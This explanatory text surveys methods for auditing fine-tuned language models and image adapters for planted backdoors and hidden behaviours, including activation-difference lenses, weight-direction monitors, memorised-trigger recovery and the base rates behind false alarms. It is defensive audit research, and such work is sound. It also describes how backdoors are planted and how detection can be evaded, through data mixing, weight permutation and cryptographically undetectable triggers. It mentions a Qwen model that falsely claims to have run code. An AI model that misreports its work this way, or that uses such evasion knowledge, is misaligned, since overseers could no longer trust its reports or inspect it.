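The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen3-14B they came from. The examples were related to each hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly. For a model that opposes AI regulation, the examples were arguments for releasing advanced AI quickly. This is closer to a real audit, where the moderator's guess will rarely be exact. But Kane and colleagues chose models whose behaviour was already fairly visible before the limited training.

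The unmodified base model is also a weak control for this purpose. A cooking assistant with no hidden behaviour might learn to recommend shops faster than its base because it has already been trained on food and ingredients. Another such cooking assistant would be a better control, as in the first experiment, though a moderator may not be able to find one.

Kane and colleagues say that they did not compare the method with other auditing methods in a realistic setting, and that more work is needed to establish whether it is practical. They also have no estimates of its false positive and false negative rates. A moderator who gets a positive result learns that the model may already tend to recommend the chain, but not when it does so.

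### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that an auditor can often tell what a model trained on from the way it processes unrelated text. They gave the base and fine-tuned models 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference:

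d_j = mean of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_base(j)].

Because the texts are unrelated, averaging the activation differences across them mostly removes what is specific to each text and leaves the change that fine-tuning made regardless of subject. The Activation Difference Lens converts this average vector into words in two ways. It inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model output the most closely related tokens, and it adds a scaled-up version to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary", and with the scaled-up vector added, a request for a joke about a barista produced text about cake-baking methods.

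Minder and colleagues gave these results to an investigator agent and tested it on 33 model organisms. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the results succeeded in 39%. Specific details were harder to recover. The agent earned a grade of at least four out of five for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the lens.

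For the cooking assistant, the lens will most likely produce a list of words about food, because it shows what the training examples had in common and most of them were recipes.

### Watching the directions of the weight change

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the weight change to decide what to look for in the activations. Its tool, WeightWatch, breaks down the change in two matrices in every layer and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each, which are those where fine-tuning most changed what the matrix adds to the activations.

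WeightWatch then processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it. After n similar conversations, the chance that the latest one set a new low or high for a given direction is at most about 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after about 256,000 conversations.

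Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model. WeightWatch flagged between 56% and 100% of the conversations that contained the trigger, with false positive rates of at most 1.04% on ordinary conversations. It did best on LoRA models, where it caught every triggered conversation for four of the five kinds. The fifth had triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations and so had probably widened the range that WeightWatch treated as normal.

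WeightWatch suits a company that wants to monitor a model it runs for many users. A moderator reviewing a new upload would have to supply the conversations herself, and Zhong and Raghunathan note that the tool can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant for that situation. The variant ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it aligns with the input directions that fine-tuning changed, much like the weight-guided searches for image adapters.

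A creator can also interfere with the comparison by reordering the model's internal dimensions. This would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but make the difference between its weights and the base weights meaningless. That difference would also be suspiciously large, so an auditor who checks its size could detect the reordering.

### Recovering a memorised trigger

A backdoored model may have memorised some of the examples that taught it the behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this memorisation to recover the trigger from the suspect model alone.

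Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model then often writes out its own training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these texts and tries pieces of them as candidate triggers in front of simple questions. It looks for three effects:

- The model pays little attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt.
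- Its next tokens become more predictable.
- The answer it would have given without the candidate becomes less likely.

The last two effects amount to low diversity and low overlap, but the overlap is with the same model's normal answers rather than a base model's.

To confirm a candidate trigger, the scanner checks whether adding it makes the answers to 24 questions much more alike. This test flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that write insecure code, but there it used a separate test that counts security flaws. The scanner can propose a trigger without knowing the hidden behaviour, but it needs a suitable test to confirm that the trigger has an effect.

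Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time, so that token alone would serve as a carrier prompt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for fixed triggers, so a condition that users can express in many ways, such as having just moved house, may not produce a recurring string. The Harry Potter backdoor has the same kind of condition, and the only related text among the model's 512 samples did not contain the trigger. Activation matching still ranked that text second. An auditor could therefore use the suspect model to generate prompts and rank them by activation gap.

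### Whether results on model organisms carry over

Most of these tests used models trained to have one hidden behaviour. Minder and colleagues suspected that this narrow training explains why their lens works so well. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always making words about baking more likely, even at the start of an unrelated text.

They tested this by replacing the component of each fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector with the base model's values. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three also predicted general web text better, as expected if the vector represents overfitting. The third model's result was unclear because replacing activations in other directions also disrupted that model.

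They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data, adding between 4,000 and 80,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even 4,000 added texts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 added texts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 in any setting. With 80,000, text produced with the difference vector was hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than ordinary answers were.

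Llama 3.2 1B lost its readable traces after the smallest amount of mixing, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept more of what they had learned. A creator could therefore deliberately hide a topic from the lens with little loss of learning, and one who trained on varied data for ordinary reasons might hide it by accident. Minder and colleagues also found few or no traces of broad training for general conversation.

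This weakness probably doesn't affect every method equally. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own backdoored models, 90% of the data was ordinary instructions and answers. The behaviour was therefore more diluted than in any of Minder and colleagues' mixtures, yet the activation gap remained large. A narrow condition may even help, because the model still has to distinguish that condition from everything else. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' output probabilities, reports a more modest result, with one pass finding words related to about a third of the planted biases.

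Behaviours that nobody planted for a test are more informative. In a widely used OLMo model, WeightWatch flagged requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The word "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's most extreme conversations, against 0.5% for a Llama model that processed the same conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan traced the topic to OLMo's public training data. This shows that the weight change can retain traces of a specific topic even after broad training.

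Limited-parameter fine-tuning also worked on two such behaviours. Google's Gemma model, which sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation, recovered this tendency with a smaller share of the parameters than two other models needed. A Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the parameters, its R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. But other researchers had already discovered Gemma's distress and Qwen's false claims, so Kane and colleagues knew which examples to write.

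Activation matching gave its weakest results on the possible censorship of Chinese politics, the only behaviour tested that came from a company's own general training. For Qwen2.5, politically sensitive prompts scored well above average, while a similar comparison of two Llama models showed no increase. For DeepSeek, these prompts had a z-score of only 0.9, and no relevant group appeared in the top ten.

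## False alarms, missed behaviour and what a score supports

Each of the moderator's methods for scoring the landscape adapter can mislead her. A high score may come from a harmless feature of the training, and a low score may only mean that she looked in the wrong place. She can test most explanations for a false alarm with a control, a second measurement with the harmless cause but without the hidden concept.

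### Overtrained adapters

An adapter that trains for a long time on a few pictures starts to reproduce them, including their poses, backgrounds and lighting. Its outputs become more alike, even for prompts barely related to the training subject. This kind of training normally repeats each picture many times. Qiu and colleagues trained each of their own Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters for 3,000 steps on at most 50 pictures, so the average picture was used at least 60 times.

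To test whether overtraining explains a score, the moderator can train a harmless adapter on landscapes she has checked herself, using the same base model, rank, learning rate and number of steps as the uploaded adapter. Training programs often save these settings in the adapter file. She then measures coherence on the suspicious prompt with her own adapter. If coherence rises as much as it did with the uploaded adapter, the training settings are enough to explain the rise.

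One control is weak evidence, because two runs with the same settings can differ by chance. Suppose she trains k controls and the uploaded adapter scores higher than all of them. If the upload were a harmless adapter of the same kind, the probability of this would be 1/(k + 1), so she would need 19 controls to bring it down to 5%. That is too much work for every upload, but it may be reasonable before a serious accusation.

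Liu and Zhang trained matched controls for a similar purpose, but with the same settings as the backdoored adapters. A moderator has to match the settings of the uploaded adapter, which she may not know if the uploader has removed them from the file.

### Models that have lost diversity

Preference tuning trains a generator to produce pictures people like. The pictures are usually scored by a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human ratings. Preference tuning can make outputs more alike without teaching the generator any particular concept.

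*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes generators that drift towards pictures the reward model rates highly, such as smooth, glossy or overexposed ones. Generators tuned with existing methods score well on automated measures of human preference, but their pictures lose much of their variety.

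Chen and colleagues looked for this loss of variety across prompts that explicitly asked for different people, styles, layouts and tones. The loss matters for SCOPE, the search method by Qiu and colleagues, because its final ranking rewards prompts whose pictures agree with those of other prompts. If a preference-tuned model produces the same glossy face for many prompts, those prompts could also score well.

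*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measured variety among pictures generated from the same prompt, which is closer to output diversity as defined here. It compared its own tuning method with DPO, a common method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The DPO model's pictures were less varied than those from the paper's method throughout training, and the gap widened over time.

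Ordinary prompts provide the control. Suppose the coherence gain W_A − W_B is 0.28 for the suspicious prompt and averages 0.20 on thirty ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The suspicious prompt is then two standard deviations above the average, about where the highest of thirty ordinary prompts would fall by chance. If the ordinary average were 0.02 with the same standard deviation, a gain of 0.28 would be 6.5 standard deviations above it.

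Distillation, which trains a fast generator to imitate a slower one, can have a similar effect. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) optimises the starting noise to try to recover lost variety in trained generators, including SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL. If a creator fine-tuned SDXL-Turbo, the auditor should compare the result with SDXL-Turbo, not SDXL. Some adapters only make a generator faster, and an auditor who uses one has to load it into both models.

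A reference model that has already lost diversity can also hide a learned concept, as strong guidance can, because coherence is already high and can rise only a little. The moderator could try noise optimisation on both models to see whether the woman's face persists while the rest of the picture becomes more varied. This would be a new use of the method, and it might also find unusual noise for which the adapter doesn't produce her face.

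The choice of reference model also matters for language models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that preference tuning reduces the variety of answers, although some model families lose more of it during the preceding supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. The paper's own results show that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than its target. An auditor who compares a fine-tuned chat model with the raw model from before any chat training may therefore see low semantic entropy on many questions, so the chat model the creator started from is a better reference.

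None of these studies measures how often preference tuning or distillation triggers a hidden-concept detector. SCOPE's benchmark doesn't measure this rate either, because it contains only adapters for people, characters and styles.

### A wrong base model

Comparing an upload with the wrong base model is most likely to cause a false alarm when the upload is a complete model, because the comparison then includes changes the uploader never made.

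If a complete model was made by merging a LoRA adapter into its base, the moderator can identify that base by subtracting each likely candidate from the model and looking for a low-rank difference. An adapter of rank 32 changes each weight matrix by a matrix of rank at most 32. In a 768 × 768 matrix, the difference from the true base therefore has at most 32 non-zero singular values, apart from rounding errors. The difference from another base will usually have many more.

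This doesn't work after full fine-tuning, because it can change a matrix in every direction. In that case, she can compare the suspected wrong base with a harmless model descended from the same parent as the upload. If the harmless model shows the same change on the suspicious prompt, the change probably comes from the shared parent.

### Concepts the uploader declared

Even a search that works perfectly will often find a concept that the adapter's description already discloses. For example, if the uploader of a portrait adapter names the person it depicts and its activation word, producing that person's face with a different prompt does not reveal hidden behaviour.

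The moderator can check this with the target-concept discrepancy, using pictures made with the declared word as the reference. If those pictures have a coherence of 0.85, the declared word would score about 0.078. A candidate prompt with a similar score probably just produces the declared subject. If a candidate scores 0.5, she should look at what else it produces.

She should also compare faces directly, because the CLIP discrepancy between two similar-looking women may be low. For example, an adapter described as producing portraits of one woman could also produce portraits of a second woman whom the description doesn't mention.

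### How often a flag is right

These controls take time, so a platform will probably use them only on adapters that an automatic scan has flagged. The share of flags that are correct depends on the scan's error rates and on how common backdoors are.

TokenScanner, the weight scan by Liu and Zhang, flagged 96.55% of backdoored adapters and 10.95% of public adapters treated as harmless. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 adapters and 100 of them have backdoors. At these rates, the scan would flag about 97 of the backdoored adapters and 1,084 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

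With the stricter threshold, the detection rate is 84.29% and the false-alarm rate is 5.24%. The scan finds 84 backdoors and wrongly flags 519 harmless adapters, so about 14% of the flags are correct. That share is higher than before, but the scan misses 16 backdoors instead of 3.

The table gives the share of correct flags for other assumptions about how common backdoors are.

| Share of adapters with a backdoor | Usual threshold | Stricter threshold |
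|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 49% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Nobody knows which row best matches a real platform. Liu and Zhang's test set doesn't help settle this because they deliberately backdoored half of its adapters.

At the usual threshold, TokenScanner flags 96.55% of backdoored adapters and 10.95% of harmless ones, so a backdoored adapter is 8.8 times as likely to be flagged. If 1 in 100 adapters has a backdoor, a flag raises the odds of a backdoor from 1:99 to about 1:11. At the stricter threshold, a flag multiplies the odds by 16.1. It would have to multiply them by 99 to be as likely to be right as wrong. At its usual detection rate, TokenScanner could do this only if it flagged fewer than about 1% of harmless adapters.

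The same problem affects published precision figures. When Liu and Zhang adapted TokenScanner to judge individual prompts, its average precision was 96.26% in tests that used 500 triggered and 500 clean prompts per model. With the same average true positive rate (95.91%) and false positive rate (3.65%), only about 21% of alarms would be correct if 1 prompt in 100 contained a trigger.

A scan with many false alarms can still save a platform a lot of work. In the example, it flags 1,181 of 10,000 adapters, including 97 of the 100 backdoored ones. Checking five candidate tokens for each flagged adapter with BlackMirror, at about 25 seconds per prompt, would take about 41 hours.

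Suppose a second test, run only on the adapters that the first test flagged, finds 90% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 87 backdoored and 54 harmless adapters, so 62% of the final flags would be correct. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but both could easily flag a harmless adapter because of a legitimate activation word such as "ohwx". A platform should therefore measure the second test's error rates on adapters that the first has already flagged.

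### Why a search can miss a concept

SCOPE searches short English words and phrases in plain ASCII letters, so it cannot try triggers with accented or non-Latin characters. Liu and Zhang's test included 240 adapters whose triggers were characters from other alphabets that look like Latin letters. TokenScanner, which scans the complete vocabulary, flagged all of them and ranked the trigger first each time. SCOPE could find such a concept only through some other word.

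SCOPE also composes longer words only from alphabetic fragments, so it cannot form a string that mixes letters and digits. Qiu and colleagues tested it on adapters whose trigger is such a string. For each of 29 people, they trained two adapters on each of two base models, one with the person's name as its trigger and the other with a meaningless string. Both adapters in a pair used the same pictures and settings. The table gives the mean target-concept discrepancy of the prompts that SCOPE found.

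| Base model and concept | Readable name | Meaningless string |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, real people | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, invented people | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| SDXL, real people | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| SDXL, invented people | 0.212 | 0.358 |
| All adapters | 0.129 | 0.252 |

The average for invented people on SDXL is above 0.3, Qiu and colleagues' cut-off for counting a concept as present, although they emphasise that the overall average stays below it. Adapters of invented people are probably the closest match to an adapter of a private individual, whom the base model hasn't learned to depict and whose name the uploader has replaced with a code.

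An average of 0.252 also doesn't guarantee the right face. PEZ averaged 0.190 on anime characters, yet its prompt for Chun-Li produced images of other characters. For a person hidden behind a code, PAIA may be more reliable if photographs of that person are available, because odd trigger words didn't reduce its performance.

Qiu and colleagues ran only one test against a creator who trains adapters specifically to evade the search. SCOPE missed the concept in 4.0% of the adapters that kept their function.

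An auditor who uses the right prompt can still miss a behaviour whose outputs vary, such as a trigger that adds the same small logo to otherwise different scenes. BlackMirror's object-by-object check helps only if the vision-language model detects the logo.

A comparison with the base model also fails when the base already has the behaviour. Suppose the uploader started from a community model already trained on the woman's pictures. Both models draw her for the same word, so D is close to zero. The auditor can compare the upload with an earlier ancestor, such as the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. This will reveal the woman, along with everything else that changed between the two models, but it won't show who added her.

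If an adapter has several equally strong concepts, SCOPE may stop at lakes. To search again, the moderator could first remove the adapter's response to the word that SCOPE has already found. If h is the unit vector for "lake" at a given layer, she can replace ΔW with

ΔW′ = ΔW − (ΔW h)hᵀ.

The changed adapter does not respond to h, because ΔW′h = 0, and its response to any input orthogonal to h is unchanged. She would probably have to remove several related words, such as "shore" and "mountain", before the search found the word for the woman. If that word is close to one of them, removing them would also weaken the response she is looking for.

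### What 10,000 clean samples rule out

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 prompts at random from a large collection, runs them all and finds nothing suspicious. If the hidden behaviour appears for a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no case at all is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the behaviour appears for less than about 0.03% of prompts drawn in that way. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples.

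Even with this bound, a service that handles one million prompts a day could have 300 cases a day, a rate of 0.03%.

The bound also assumes that the tester would recognise the behaviour every time. If she notices it only half the time, the bound doubles to 0.06%. The prompts also have to be independent. If she makes 10,000 prompts by putting 100 words into each of 100 templates, and the behaviour depends on the template, she has effectively tested only 100 cases, and the bound is about 3%.

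Random sampling gives almost no protection against a trigger that somebody chose to be rare. There are about 2.8 trillion strings of eight lowercase letters and digits. If the auditor used all 10,000 prompts to test random strings of this kind, her chance of including a particular one would be about 1 in 280 million, yet someone who knows the string can use it whenever they like. Vocabulary scans have a better chance because they test every token.

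### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there are backdoors that no practical detector can find. Their results concern classifiers, such as a bank's program for approving or rejecting loans. Whoever holds a secret key can slightly change any application so that the classifier reverses its decision.

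The first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.

The construction uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a small circuit that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for a message in another part. If it is, the circuit takes over the output. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, and seeing examples doesn't help anyone else make new ones.

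Parts and close variants of an ordinary image trigger often activate the hidden behaviour too, so they can guide a search towards the full trigger. If the trigger is a signature, a single error makes it invalid, so a search has no carrier prompts to find.

The second theorem covers an auditor who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to a specific way of training a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The attacker follows the training procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

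*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends these results to language models, assuming the attacker has a suitable method of hiding messages in text. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends them to some deeper networks, though these must also begin with a fixed random layer.

If somebody built the signature backdoor into an image generator, coherence and overlap would not detect it. For every prompt the auditor could feasibly find, the backdoored generator would produce the same pictures as the clean one, so S would be 1 and D would be zero. More pictures or a better encoder would make no difference. A clean result from these scores therefore can't certify that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor.

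The theorems do not show that such a backdoor can fit into a LoRA adapter. The signature construction adds a circuit to the network, whereas an adapter only makes low-rank changes to existing matrices. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that circuit from someone who inspects the weights. Their second construction is hidden from such an inspector, but it applies to networks with a random first layer, which are very different from an adapter added to a known base model.

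The theorems also do not make ordinary backdoors harder to detect. TokenScanner found most of the backdoored adapters in its test because the attackers trained them in the usual way, which left a strong response to the trigger. A secret key would be inconvenient for an uploader who wants many people to use an adapter depicting a real woman, because every user would need the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't depend on detection. In one, the customer supplies the random numbers used in training and requires proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. For small image adapters, a platform could more simply ask for the training pictures and captions and train the adapter itself. It would then know what the adapter learned from, although somebody would still have to look through the pictures.

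### Which generators the tests covered

All of SCOPE's results come from adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL that were loaded separately from the base model. Qiu and colleagues say they have not established how SCOPE performs on merged adapters, adapters stored at reduced precision, or generators that use a diffusion transformer instead of the older U-Net design.

TokenScanner's error rates, and so the base-rate calculations above, apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two other generators that Liu and Zhang tried, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, are diffusion transformers that also feed the prompt in through cross-attention. Some other recent generators, such as FLUX, pass text and image through shared attention layers, so the text vectors depend on the picture after the first such layer. A scan that never generates a picture could still examine the text encoder and the first layer, but it would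 have to approximate the inputs to the later layers.

The language-model tests cover a wider range of sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, but most of the tested models are model organisms.

### What each kind of evidence supports

A moderator who has ruled out the common errors still has to decide what she can claim about the landscape adapter. The table starts with the claim that needs the least evidence.

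| Claim | Evidence for it | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning changed the output for this prompt | Pictures made with matched seeds differ between the models | Different settings or a wrong base model |
| The change is specific to a concept | The prompt stands out from ordinary prompts and matched controls, and the content disappears without the suspicious word | A side effect of training on something related |
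| The concept was a training target | Differently worded prompts produce the same content, and the weights or a test with photographs point to it as well | Something that recurred in the training pictures by accident |
| The uploader concealed it | The description, tags and sample pictures leave it out, and other evidence shows that the uploader knew about it | Carelessness |
| The uploader meant to cause harm | Captions, messages or other uploads show the purpose | A legitimate purpose, such as a watermark |

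The first claim is true of nearly every fine-tuned model, so it is hardly worth reporting by itself. The second is about the strongest claim that coherence and overlap can support. She needs a different kind of evidence for the third, because a side effect can also be consistent and unlike anything the base model draws. SCOPE's use of the weights provides some, but the training pictures would be the strongest evidence.

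No measurement of the model can establish the last two claims. The moderator should keep a copy of the description from when she tested the file, since the uploader may change it later.

If the base model assigns very low probability to the cooking assistant's supermarket recommendations, fine-tuning has changed the output. If the recommendations appear only when a user mentions having just moved house, the change depends on that condition. A contract with the supermarket chain would be much better evidence of purpose than any perplexity score.

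The evidence a moderator needs depends on the action she wants to take. A scan result is enough to move an upload up the review queue. A platform that bans models of real people can remove the landscape adapter once the moderator has shown that it draws an identifiable woman whom the base model doesn't, whether or not the uploader intended this. Qiu and colleagues similarly offer SCOPE's prompts and pictures as material for human review, not as sufficient grounds for enforcement. To accuse the uploader of deception, the platform needs evidence that the uploader knew what the adapter contained.

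Concealment and harm also need separate judgements. The owner of a watermarked model has a legitimate reason to keep its trigger secret, while many uploaders on CivitAI openly labelled their models with the names of the real people depicted.
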